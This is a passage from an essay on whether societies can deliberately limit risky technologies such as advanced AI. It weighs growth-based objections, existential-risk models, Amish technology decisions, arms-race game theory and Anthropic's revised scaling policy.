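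Friedman's main example is American immigration. Hostility to immigrants rose in the 1850s, the 1880s and 1890s, the 1920s, and the 1980s and early 1990s, with more welcoming periods in between. He thinks it would be foolish to attribute every turn to the economy, but more foolish to deny that it played any part. The 1920s fit his account poorly, because Congress passed its most restrictive immigration law in 1924, when output was growing quickly. The 1930s also fit poorly, because Americans created much of their welfare state during the Depression. A review in the *Journal of Markets & Morality*, also called *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2006), finds his evidence considerable but not all of it convincing.

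South Korea changed from a dictatorship to a democracy about 25 years after its rapid growth began, which supports Friedman's view. China's record so far does not support it. Friedman expected China to become significantly more liberal and democratic within his listeners' lifetimes if its growth continued. Chinese incomes have more than tripled since he made that prediction, but in 2018 China abolished the limit on its president's terms.

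If Friedman is right, no level of income is enough to protect a society's values, because people need to keep getting richer. That is a serious objection to ending growth altogether, but a much weaker one to refusing a particular technology. Ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would satisfy Friedman as long as most people shared in it, so he gives little reason to risk extinction for 10 per cent. Growth from a technology that enriched only a few owners would not satisfy him, and he warned that American output had grown by 2.6 per cent a year over five years while the median income fell behind inflation.

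Friedman adds that governments should push growth above the rate markets produce, because families and firms ignore its effects on tolerance and democracy when they decide how much to save or invest. Economists call such effects on other people externalities. But a company that exposes everyone to a risk of extinction also creates an externality, and a government that followed Friedman's reasoning would have to count that risk as well.

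Post-growth scholars answer that stagnation harms politics mainly because jobs, pensions and debts now depend on growth. In *Managing Without Growth* (2008), the Canadian economist Peter Victor simulated an economy in which growth gradually stops. Unemployment and poverty fell in the model when people worked shorter hours and the government spent more on the poor. People might also feel they were getting ahead if they gained leisure or better health, which would fit Friedman's first step.

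This is a reasonable answer, but nobody has tested it properly. Japan is perhaps the closest case among rich democracies. Its economy has grown by less than 1 per cent a year on average since the early 1990s, and it has remained peaceful and democratic. But the Japanese did not choose slow growth, and output per worker continued to rise.

Tyler Cowen, another economist, makes a broader case for growth in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018). He thinks society should maximise sustainable growth as long as it respects human rights, and he counts leisure and the environment as part of wealth. In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)*, he describes growth as the one thing we can say is much better over time. Small differences in growth rates compound, so after a century an income that grows by 2 per cent a year is 7.2 times its starting level, compared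 with 2.7 times at 1 per cent.

Cowen's word "sustainable" allows for restraint. In *what happens when we risk civilization itself* (Cato Unbound, 2019), Eli Dourado offered him a gamble with equal chances of tripling the world's wealth and destroying civilisation. Dourado assumed that Cowen would refuse, despite an expected gain of 50 per cent. In *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility* (Cato Unbound, 2019), Cowen answered that he gives special weight to extinction and would not play double or nothing with the galaxy even at odds of 51 to 49. He thinks better institutions usually increase both growth and stability, but admits that his book offers no solution for cases where the two conflict. Advanced AI could well be such a case.

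### Problems that nobody has met yet

The physicist David Deutsch objects to restraint for a different reason. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people will always face new problems, many of them unforeseeable, and that only new knowledge can solve them. He concludes that a society that stops creating knowledge will eventually meet a problem that destroys it. Deutsch describes progress as a journey on which "every step is unsustainable until it is redeemed by the next", in a passage quoted in markkagach's *The Beginning of Infinity Handbook*. A summary by getAbstract gives the example of antibiotics. Bacteria become resistant to them, so a society that stopped looking for new drugs could not maintain even its current level of health.

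In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen popularized a similar claim, that more technology can solve any material problem, whether nature or technology caused it. Deutsch is more careful, because he doesn't promise that people will find the solution in time.

The islanders of Easter Island cut down their forests and then could no longer build canoes to fish offshore. According to a reader's notes on *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch blames their inability to solve new problems, not the loss of the trees. Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian government, gives another example in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Norse settlers in Greenland kept raising cattle as the climate cooled, and their settlement vanished, while the Inuit nearby lived by fishing and hunting. His example supports Deutsch's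 point that people have to adapt. But the Inuit survived without economic growth or a dangerous invention, so a society that gives up one or both need not be static.

Deutsch's argument is strong against H.F., who imagined 10,000 years of life much as it was in 2010, but weaker against a society that bans one line of research and continues the rest. Deutsch could answer that nobody knows in advance which knowledge people will need. Chemotherapy, for example, was discovered through research on chemical weapons. A ban may prevent useful discoveries that its supporters cannot foresee, and they should include that possible loss in the comparison.

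Deutsch also says we should judge plans and institutions by how well they correct mistakes. By that standard, extinction is the worst possible mistake, because nobody would be left to correct it. A limit on technology can be corrected if a later generation is free to lift it. By his own test, a reversible ban therefore seems better than a risk of extinction, unless the society that imposed the ban would die out before it could lift it. How likely that is depends on the other risks the society faces while the ban is in place.

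### The time of perils

Leopold Aschenbrenner built an economic model of these risks while he was a student at Columbia University. He argued that humanity may be living in a "time of perils", when it has technologies that could destroy it but is not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. He argued that faster growth would raise the risk at first but lower it in the long run. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum post, quotes an essay in which he wrote that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety."

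He later developed the model with the economist Philip Trammell. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts with the hazard rate, the chance per year of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss. If *X* is the sum of the hazard rates over all future years, humanity's chance of survival is e^(−*X*).

Suppose first that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Each level adds to *X* its hazard rate multiplied by the time people spend there, so moving twice as fast halves what each level adds. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, *X* is infinite and people will eventually perish at any speed. Otherwise, faster progress improves their chances of survival, even if the next few levels are more dangerous than the present one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924.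 The hazard rate would probably be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the last century again.

This does not explain why the hazard rate should ever fall. In the second version, people can pay to lower it. Let *A* be the most that people could consume with their technology and *x* the share that they do consume, giving up the rest for safety. Then consumption is *C* = *Ax*, and the hazard rate is

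*δ* = *kA*^α *x*^β

where *k*, α and β are positive constants. More advanced technology raises the hazard rate, and giving up consumption lowers it. A planner with a low *A* chooses *x* = 1 and spends nothing on safety. As in Jones's model, richer people value safety more, so at some point the planner starts to reduce *x*. The hazard rate rises and then falls, which economists call a Kuznets curve.

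Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with growth of 2 per cent a year, γ = 1.5, α = 1, β = 2 and a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent today. In their example, the hazard rate starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 per cent. A sudden leap that advanced technology by ten years would raise this chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. I calculate from these figures that a technology that caused such a leap would make people safer only if its one-off risk of extinction was below about 1.1 per cent.

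If people keep consumption at today's level and devote all further gains to safety, then with α = 1 and β = 2 the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/*A*. At 2 per cent growth, *X* is 0.001/0.02 = 0.05, and the chance of survival is about 95 per cent instead of 65 per cent. The planner rejects this path because they want more consumption and discount the future, but people who thought they already consumed enough could choose it. In this model, then, restraining consumption greatly improves safety, while halting technology is dangerous.

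Survival also requires γ to be above 1. Otherwise the planner never gives up enough consumption, and a catastrophe is certain in the long run. The logarithmic curve from surveys of life satisfaction has a γ of exactly 1, which is too low. The argument that growth pays for safety therefore depends on much the same assumption as Jones's argument for stopping, which is that people come to care little about consuming more as they get rich.

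### When faster growth lowers the total risk

Even with γ above 1, the result depends on where the danger comes from. The calculation above assumes that the danger comes from *having* a technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk. With transition risk, the danger comes from *developing* it. Suppose people will carry out a fixed series of dangerous experiments. If doubling the pace doubles the yearly risk, as Jones's models assume, the total risk stays the same. If it more than doubles the yearly risk, going faster is worse, unless people increase safety spending enough to compensate. Where development is the only source of danger, stopping altogether is the safest choice.

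AI probably carries both kinds of risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* distinguishes the danger of running an existing model, which builds up every month, from the danger of advancing to a more capable one. Slower development spreads the same advances over more months, so it adds to the first danger and leaves the second unchanged. A permanent limit would avoid the danger of advancing past the last permitted model, but the danger of running existing models would continue indefinitely.

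The revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. A passage from this version that appears in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) explains why that rate may still have an upper limit. If faster experimentation raises yearly risk more than proportionally, growing too fast is dangerous, but the safest rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

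Speeding up all technology together is also different from speeding up one technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve only with time, at a fixed pace. Humanity may survive if technology advances slowly enough, but catastrophe is certain if it advances faster. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* draws on their work to argue that faster AI development is the solution to AI risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result does not establish this, because it concerns faster progress in general, not in the dangerous field alone.

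The last condition is good policy. Some evidence suggests that people buy more safety as they get richer. Besides the growing share of health spending that Jones described, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points to the sharp rise in research on alternative energy. But health care mostly protects the person who buys it, while preventing extinction protects everyone, so people may prefer to let others pay for it. In a forum discussion of the earlier paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter cites the researcher Carl Shulman's objection that the paper treats safety policy as a single decision by the whole world.

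Competition can prevent the turn to safety even when everybody would benefit from it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing to build AGI. When the market is large enough, they race even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on the size of the market. Growiec and Prettner add that if people fix an AI's values before they recognise the danger, the AI might underestimate it.

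Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could cancel or reverse their result, though they think the failure would have to be severe and lasting. They also say their result is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies, because growth makes people safer mainly by bringing strict regulation sooner. They write that if Andreessen is read as opposing any large sacrifice of consumption for safety, their paper does not support that view.

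### How long it is safe to stand still

Deutsch's argument and the time of perils model both imply that a society cannot stand still forever, but it matters a great deal whether the limit is fifty years or fifty thousand.

Example (with invented numbers for the technology):

Suppose a technology carries a one-off 5 per cent risk of extinction. If people survive its introduction, it removes every other extinction risk permanently. Without it, they face a constant background risk *b* each year, so their chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*bt*). Standing still becomes the worse bet when this chance falls below 95 per cent, which happens after

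*t* = −ln(0.95)/*b* ≈ 0.0513/*b*

| Background risk each year | Years until standing still is the worse bet |
|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 51 |
| 0.05 per cent | 103 |
| 0.01 per cent | 513 |
| 1 in 870,000 | about 44,600 |
| 1 in a million | about 51,300 |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 0.1 per cent for today's annual risk. They also cite an estimate that natural extinction risk is below 1 in 870,000 a year, based on the record of natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammals. If both figures are right, nature accounts for at most about a thousandth of the present risk, and the rest comes from human activity, including nuclear weapons and engineered diseases.

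Whether stopping growth is safe therefore depends on which risks the restraint covers. A society that refused AI but left its nuclear arsenals and laboratories as they are would have about 51 years. If it also cut the background risk to a tenth of its current level, by dismantling weapons and controlling dangerous research, it would have about 500. It could not easily get the risk down to the natural level, because people would still know how to build nuclear weapons.

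A supporter of the technology must also avoid counting the danger it creates as part of the background risk. Leigh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction over the coming century. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord attributed about 1 in 10 to AI alone. The remaining risk is roughly 7 per cent a century, which gives about 67 years in the example. Using the full 1 in 6 would give only 28 years.

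The assumption that the technology removes all other risks is also generous. If it removed half of a 0.1 per cent background risk, the break-even point would move from 51 to 103 years. If it removed none, standing still would always be safer.

Finally, people can delay the technology without giving it up, as Binder recommends. If the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year and 20 years of research could halve the one-off risk from 5 to 2.5 per cent, waiting would raise the chance of survival from 95 to 95.6 per cent. This supports a safety pause, but anyone defending a permanent limit has to show that people can keep the background risk very low, or explain why survival in the distant future matters less.

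### Speeding up protection and slowing down danger

People can also change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" for speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that this may work better than changing the pace of technology as a whole. To prevent pandemics, for example, governments could support vaccines and discourage technologies that make it easier to engineer pathogens.

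In Leigh's account, extinction risk rises with a society's dangerous capability and falls with its defensive capacity, so what matters is which grows faster. In biology, governments can slow the growth of dangerous capability by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tightening laboratory security. They can build defences with wastewater monitoring, rapid tests and vaccines that researchers can quickly adapt to a new disease. Leigh expects markets to provide too little defence, because its benefits go largely to rivals and future generations, while the profits from a new capability go to the company that develops it.

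*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* applies a similar idea within an AI company. In its scenario, development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The company could instead put all its computing power into safety research for a time before following the same path of development. By then its computing power would have grown, so development would need a smaller share of it, and the rest could go to more safety research. This lowers the risk to 8 per cent, while customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of services. These figures come from one group's judgements about AI risk, and the result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

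This approach answers much of Deutsch and Aschenbrenner's objections to restraint, because a society can keep creating knowledge and paying for safety while it refuses particular technologies. But it is difficult to separate the dangerous technologies from the protective ones. As Leigh points out, better modelling helps people design both vaccines and pathogens. AI may be the hardest case, because it could speed up defensive research in many fields and is itself one of the main dangers.

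### The cost of delay

The largest numbers in the debate come from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster could support 10²³ people at a time. Humanity would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delayed settling there. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

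Bostrom concludes from these numbers that anyone who wants to maximise total wellbeing should always put safety before speed, even though the numbers seem to favour the fastest possible progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a small part of the future, whereas extinction wastes all of it. If the opportunity lasts a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses about 1 per cent of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of at least that length.

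By the same calculation, a 50-year pause would lose only a twenty-millionth of the future. But if the background risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would also face about a 5 per cent chance of extinction from other causes during the pause, which matters far more than the lost time.

Unlike a long pause, a permanent halt could meet Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers anything that permanently and drastically reduces the potential of intelligent life from Earth. A society that lived comfortably on Earth and never went further would meet that definition, even if everyone in it had enough. *Astronomical Waste* therefore strongly supports a long safety pause but is also one of the strongest objections to a sufficiency argument with no end date.

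Defenders of sufficiency can reply that possible people have no claim to exist, so if humanity never settles other galaxies, the people who would have lived there lose nothing. Bostrom's later models use this person-affecting view. Leigh finds it hard to believe that future lives worth living have no moral value at all. But someone could give them some value without multiplying it by 10²³, or could think that a decent future for humanity matters more than the number of people in it.

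Discounting the future would also shrink Bostrom's numbers to almost nothing, but it has strange results of its own. Leigh notes that at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, one life today would be worth more than 8 billion lives in 500 years.

A defender who sets possible people aside also loses a powerful reason to avoid extinction, since most of what extinction would destroy lies in the future. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a view that counts only people now alive should put more weight on speed, because they need medical advances to arrive before they die of old age. This leads back to his comparison with surgery. To resist both arguments, a defender could hold that humanity's survival matters a great deal, that adding more people to a flourishing civilisation matters much less, and that people alive today have had enough years of life or can get them safely.

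## How a society could set a limit and keep it

Even if most people in a country accepted the whole sufficiency argument and wanted to forgo a technology, somebody would have to decide what counts as enough, and those who disagreed could fairly ask who gave the decision-makers that right. The country would also have to keep to the limit while other countries and companies continued developing the technology. Setting a limit fairly and keeping it are separate problems, since a limit chosen fairly by voters can collapse within a year and a dictator can enforce an unfair one for decades.

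### Tools that defeat their own purpose

The social critic Ivan Illich wanted people to limit their "tools", which for him included institutions such as schools and hospitals as well as machines. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), he argued that every tool has a natural scale. If it grows past a certain point, it first frustrates the purpose people made it for, and soon afterwards it threatens society.

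Illich described two "watersheds" in the history of medicine. Around 1913, patients began to have a better than even chance of getting effective treatment from a trained doctor. Over the next few decades, simple things such as clean water and soap did a great deal of good. By the mid-1950s, in his view, further treatment was causing more suffering than it relieved. His examples include drug-resistant microbes, genetic damage from X-rays before birth, and longer lives spent attached to machines.

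Ivan Illich made a similar argument about cars in *Energy and Equity* (1974). He calculated that a typical American man spent 1,600 hours a year on his car, including the hours he worked to pay for it, and travelled 7,500 miles. That is less than five miles an hour, not much faster than walking.

If Illich is right about a particular tool, premise 4 (that further gains do not justify the risk) is easy to defend, because there are no further gains. But he needs evidence for each tool, and the evidence on medicine is against him. Since 1955, American life expectancy has risen from about 70 to 79 years, and infant mortality has fallen by almost four fifths. Illich thought no society could measure harms such as loneliness and prolonged suffering. If so, nobody can show that medicine has passed the second watershed. His argument about cars is stronger because people can count the hours they spend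 on them.

Illich wanted citizens to set the limits through politics instead of leaving them to experts. He expected the result to be "a series of temporary agreements", which people would keep adjusting as their interests and knowledge changed. He doubted that any government of his time could reorganise society in this way. His one possible exception was China under Mao, whose "barefoot doctors" he admired, but this is hard to reconcile with his view that people should choose their own limits.

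### Limits that people give themselves

The philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis called a society autonomous when its members know that they made its laws and can change them. They can't rely on a god or law of nature to set their limits, so they have to limit themselves. One of his examples was a legal procedure in ancient Athens that let a citizen prosecute another for proposing an unlawful decree, even after the assembly had passed it. This gave the people a way to reconsider their own vote.

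The economist Giorgos Kallis applied this idea to the environment in *Limits* (2019). He thinks people could choose limits because they prefer the life that results, and that environmentalists are wrong to present limits as something nature imposes on people whose wants are endless.

In *From planetary to societal boundaries* (2021), Ulrich Brand, Giorgos Kallis and colleagues call for "collectively defined self-limitation", in which societies debate and set their own boundaries. The difficulty is that a limit adopted by majority vote is an ordinary prohibition, rather than self-limitation, for anyone who voted against it.

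### How the Amish decide on a technology

The Amish, of whom there are about 400,000 in North America, are the best-known people who regularly make decisions of this kind. They live in church districts of roughly 20 to 40 households, and each district has its own largely unwritten rules, the *Ordnung*. The details differ between districts, but Donald Kraybill, a sociologist who studied the Amish for decades, describes a process much like this:

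1. A member starts using a new device or asks whether it is acceptable. The leaders may tolerate it for a while to see what happens.
2. Members and leaders discuss its effects on the community. They ask, for instance, whether it would draw families apart, encourage people to show off, or make them depend on outsiders.
3. They look for a compromise. Many districts forbid a telephone in the house but allow a shared one in a shed at the end of the lane.
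4. Twice a year, before communion, the leaders set out the *Ordnung* and ask the baptised men and women whether they agree. If there is serious conflict, the district postpones communion.
5. Church leaders visit a member who breaks a rule and ask for a confession. The district may expel and shun someone who persistently refuses.

Example:

In the 1960s, dairies told Amish farmers in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, to store their milk in refrigerated tanks. Farmers who refused would have lost their market, but the tanks normally needed electricity from the public grid, which the Amish avoid. The bishops accepted the tanks on condition that diesel engines ran the cooling and the dairies did not collect milk on Sundays.

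The Amish ask whether a device would damage something they value, which is the ground McKibben relied on, rather than measuring how much is enough. They can change a rule if it works badly. But they share a faith and know one another personally, advantages that a country of 50 million people lacks. They also restrain their use of technology, not its development. Amish families go to hospitals and buy diesel engines that other people invented, so their example does not show that a whole civilisation could stop inventing such things.

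Young Amish people choose baptism at around 20, and those who leave before then are not shunned. About 85 per cent stay. This is good evidence of consent, but it is imperfect because Amish children usually leave school at about 14. When the US Supreme Court allowed this in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), Justice Douglas objected in part that the Court had not asked most of the children involved what they wanted.

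### The objection that a state should be neutral

Many liberals think a state, unlike a church, should not ask its members to share a view of the good life. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in his essay *Liberalism* (1978) that governments should be as neutral as possible about what makes a life good. If a government bans a technology because its citizens have enough, it takes sides against any citizen who values discovery, or another 50 years of life, above contentment.

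Defenders of limits can reply that developing the technology imposes a way of life too. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner compared innovations to acts of legislation, because both can fix the framework of public life for generations. People who never wanted a car still live in cities that planners designed for cars, though nobody asked them to vote on it.

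In 1989 the philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguished neutral effects, which hardly any policy has, from neutral reasons, and this distinction weakens the reply. A government can allow cars without claiming that driving is a better way to live. On this view, pedestrians are not entitled to ban driving in the name of the good life just because cars put them at a disadvantage. But the reply still shows that supporters of development also need a justification, especially when governments pay for the research, grant the patents and build the roads.

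State neutrality is a bigger problem for some grounds of restraint than for others. Citizens with different ideals can share a reason for limits that protect people from a danger they have not accepted, and Casal's argument about rights gives a reason of this kind. McKibben's argument about meaning is much harder to reconcile with neutrality, because acting on it would require the state to enforce a contested view of what gives life value.

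### What deliberation could settle

A society could decide such questions through a citizens' assembly, in which people chosen by lot hear evidence, discuss it and vote. France held one on climate policy in 2019 and 2020, with 150 members. They recommended many restrictions, but about 65 per cent voted against a proposal from some members to cut the working week from 35 to 28 hours. Keynes had predicted a fifteen-hour week ninety years earlier, but most members who voted, after time to think about it, did not want even this much extra leisure at the likely loss of income.

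An assembly can therefore give a definite answer about how much is enough, though it may not be the answer defenders of sufficiency hope for. It could also judge what level of risk is acceptable for a given benefit and which needs deserve an exception. It could not determine how large the risk is, and its members could not consent on behalf of people in other countries or people not yet born.

Those who lose the vote need some protection. Under a local limit, such as a ban on cars in one town, they can move away. But if a technology might kill everyone, people who object to its development have nowhere safe to go, and a ban on it would have to apply in every country to work, so people who object to the ban couldn't move away either. A fair ban would therefore need other safeguards, such as a narrow definition of what it covers and exceptions for urgent medical needs. It should probably also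 expire after some years unless people vote to renew it, making it one of Illich's temporary agreements.

### Why a rival changes what is enough

Military security depends on what foreign governments build, while having enough food or warmth mostly does not. A country that was safe last year may be in danger if its rival has since developed a better weapon. Similarly, a profitable company can fail when a competitor brings out a better product.

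Example (with invented numbers):

Countries A and B each have a wellbeing of 100. Each country that builds a powerful technology lowers the wellbeing of both by 10, because of the risk of an accident. If only one builds it, that country gains 20 from its lead and the other loses 30 in security. The first number in each cell is A's result, and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
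| **A holds back** | 100, 100 | 60, 110 |
| **A builds** | 110, 60 | 80, 80 |

Suppose that 90 is enough. If both countries hold back, each has 100. If only B builds, A falls to 60, although its people have the same homes and hospitals as before. If A then builds too, it rises to 80. Each country does better by building, whether or not the other builds, so both end up with 80 when they could have had 100. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

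Sufficiency can change the game. If the people of A have enough and give no weight to the gain of 20, building alone is worth only 90 to them. They should then hold back if they expect B to do the same. If *p* is the probability that B holds back, restraint is better for A when

100*p* + 60(1 − *p*) > 90*p* + 80(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be above two thirds. If they give the gain a tenth of its normal weight, *p* must be above 71 per cent, and if they give it half or more, they should always build. So if the people of both countries believe that they have enough, they no longer have a motive to get ahead, but they still have to worry about falling behind. They need good evidence of what the other side is doing.

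In 1969, President Nixon said that he preferred "sufficiency" to superiority as a goal for American nuclear forces. A country that can still retaliate after a surprise attack gains little from more warheads. But if its rival builds missile defences, the same number of warheads may no longer be enough. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore limited such defences by treaty in 1972. The treaty lasted for 30 years, until the United States withdrew.

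Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people are too quick to assume that AI development is an arms race. In one game she describes, a player who builds spends one unit. Building carries a 50 per cent chance of a disaster in which everyone loses ten units. Otherwise, a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Someone who builds alone can expect to lose one unit, so it is better for both to hold back. But if one player builds, the other can expect to lose six units by joining in and ten by holding back.

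With these payoffs, each player should build regardless of the other if the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent, and neither should build if it is above 90 per cent. Between those limits, each should do whatever the other does. Grace stresses that the numbers are made up. Extinction would be far worse than losing to a rival, and if it counts as a loss of 100 units instead of ten, the lower limit falls from 45 to about 8 per cent, while the upper limit stays at 90. At a 10 per cent risk, then, both players would prefer mutual restraint, but each would still build if it expected the other to.

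Grace's more detailed model divides each player's effort between safety and speed. In one case, the risk of doom is only 7 per cent and the rival puts all its effort into speed. The other player's best strategy is still to work entirely on safety, because the rival can use half of that work. This result depends on the rival being willing to use the safety work, and Grace says her models probably aren't very good.

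### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, saying it would pause if its models reached certain dangerous abilities before it had suitable safeguards. It replaced that policy on 24 February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". The company argues that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic could no longer do useful safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

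In the February version, Anthropic still promised to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

- If it had a clear lead, it would delay until it could make a strong case that the model was safe, or until it no longer believed the lead was significant.
- If all its close competitors could make strong safety cases, it would delay until its own protections were at least as good.

It did not promise to delay if a reckless competitor was close behind. A player in the middle range of Grace's game should behave this way, holding back when the others do or when they are too far behind to matter.

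Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. Its staff had found it hard to tell whether a model had passed a danger threshold, because the tests were too weak to prove the risk either high or low. They also thought a single company might be unable to meet the strictest security standards without government help.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because from the second version onwards an escape clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a threshold without equivalent ones. In their view, the new version changed the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards that it would weaken if others did not match them, and now it begins with weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do. They conclude that an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not have kept.

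The new policy may be reasonable for Anthropic and still make a race more likely. In the example with two countries, A holds back only if it is fairly confident that B will too, and a public promise to pause is one of the few things that could give A that confidence. Williams and Freund note that 11 other companies had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and worry that some of them will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own.

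None of this was a sufficiency argument. Anthropic's promise concerned danger, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping AI development would be undesirable because its benefits are so great. But a company that stopped because people had enough would still face the same competitors, and it could not tell its investors that it would resume once the technology was safe.

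In the same essay, published in November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, without waiting for anyone else. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that he considers this a substantial delay when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the news. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* warns against reading much into the rise, since index funds had to buy the shares that day. Its more important complaint is that nobody outside the company can check the original date or the new one. A company can clearly bear a short delay by itself, but competitors who cannot verify the delay have little reason to respond with one of their own.

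### Whether restraint ever lasts

Some people think all such efforts are pointless because any technology that can exist will exist. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that advances in automation give such a strong competitive advantage that a law against them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". The economist Noah Smith, who quotes Vinge in Noahpinion, thinks frightened governments could slow AI but not halt it. He adds that halving the rate of progress might only postpone a dangerous threshold from 2032 to 2037.

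Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, calls this kind of reasoning technological determinism and notes that AI companies profit when people believe it. He gives the example of smartphones, which seemed to be a fact of life until American school districts began to ban them. The bans show that people can restrict the use of a technology, but the phones themselves continued to improve.

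One case of lasting restraint would refute the claim that restraint *never* lasts. Knowing why people held back in the past helps in judging whether sufficiency could produce such a case.

Japan's reduction of firearms is the most famous example. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin described how the Japanese learned to make guns after Portuguese traders brought some in 1543, and used many of them in their civil wars. In the seventeenth century the Tokugawa rulers restricted gun-making to licensed smiths, and Perrin argued that warriors largely returned to the sword for over 200 years. Later historians have disputed much of this. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), shows that villagers kept many guns to protect their crops from animals, and the authorities kept guns too. The decline was mainly in the use of guns in war and the effort to improve them,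 because the wars had ended. This lack of demand was probably the main cause, along with the rulers' wish to stay in control. After American warships arrived in 1853, the Japanese quickly rearmed, much as the payoff table would predict.

Supersonic airliners failed mostly because of cost. The US Congress stopped paying for Boeing's version in 1971, after a campaign by opponents who also objected to its noise and possible damage to the atmosphere. Britain and France built Concorde, but only 14 entered airline service, and the last flew in 2003. Most passengers preferred a cheap seat to a fast one. In that limited sense they had enough speed, though they might have chosen the faster flight at the same price. In 1973 the United States also banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. The ban had lasted more than 50 years when President Trump ordered officials to repeal it in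 June 2025.

Human germline editing is a better example of deliberate restraint. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found policies on it in 96 countries, 75 of which prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. None expressly permitted it. China imprisoned He Jiankui, who edited the twins' genes. Grace finds it notable that countries have held back without an explicit agreement, even though engineered citizens might make them more competitive.

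The main reason for restraint on human germline editing was the danger that a mistake could pass to later generations. Sufficiency was also a reason, since most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have a healthy child by screening embryos. In 2017, a committee of the US National Academies recommended allowing germline editing only where there was no reasonable alternative. This condition makes a rule out of the second half of premise 2 (that people can get what matters without the technology). The restraint is still recent, though, and by 2025 American start-ups were raising money for research on editing embryos.

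*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists many more technologies that people delayed or abandoned. The table combines some of his cases with one of Grace's. The reasons in the first two rows are partly inferred.

| Technology | What happened | What probably did most of the work |
|---|---|---|
| National nuclear weapons programmes | States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 that they began or considered | Mixed, but some states had enough security through an ally |
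| Edward Teller's 10-gigaton bomb | It never left the drawing board | Sufficiency, since existing bombs could already destroy a city |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Governments cancelled them | Danger and cost |
| A Soviet "internet" | A committee ended the project | Politics |
| Strep A vaccines | US regulators banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s | Danger |

The last row also shows a danger of restraint. Strep A infections killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide, and although a vaccine would not have saved all of them, the caution may have led to many deaths.

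Maas thinks that surveys like his undercount restraint, because people remember dangerous weapons and forget those that nobody built. They may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked. He admits that the true motive for abandoning a technology is often hard to establish. Grace adds that economic pressure to develop a technology may be weaker than people think. Infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year, but nobody seriously tried to turn penicillin into a drug until 1939, eleven years after Alexander Fleming noticed its effect.

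The historical cases show that restraint can last, but they give less support to a limit on a technology that many people want and that their rivals could use against them. Maas expects AI to be harder to restrain than most of his examples. States and companies have found it easier to give up technologies that needed long development with no profitable use along the way, that a single institution controlled, or that the public disliked. A company that edits embryos has little to sell before the first healthy child is born, whereas AI companies can sell each model while they build the next.

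## What would count as enough AI

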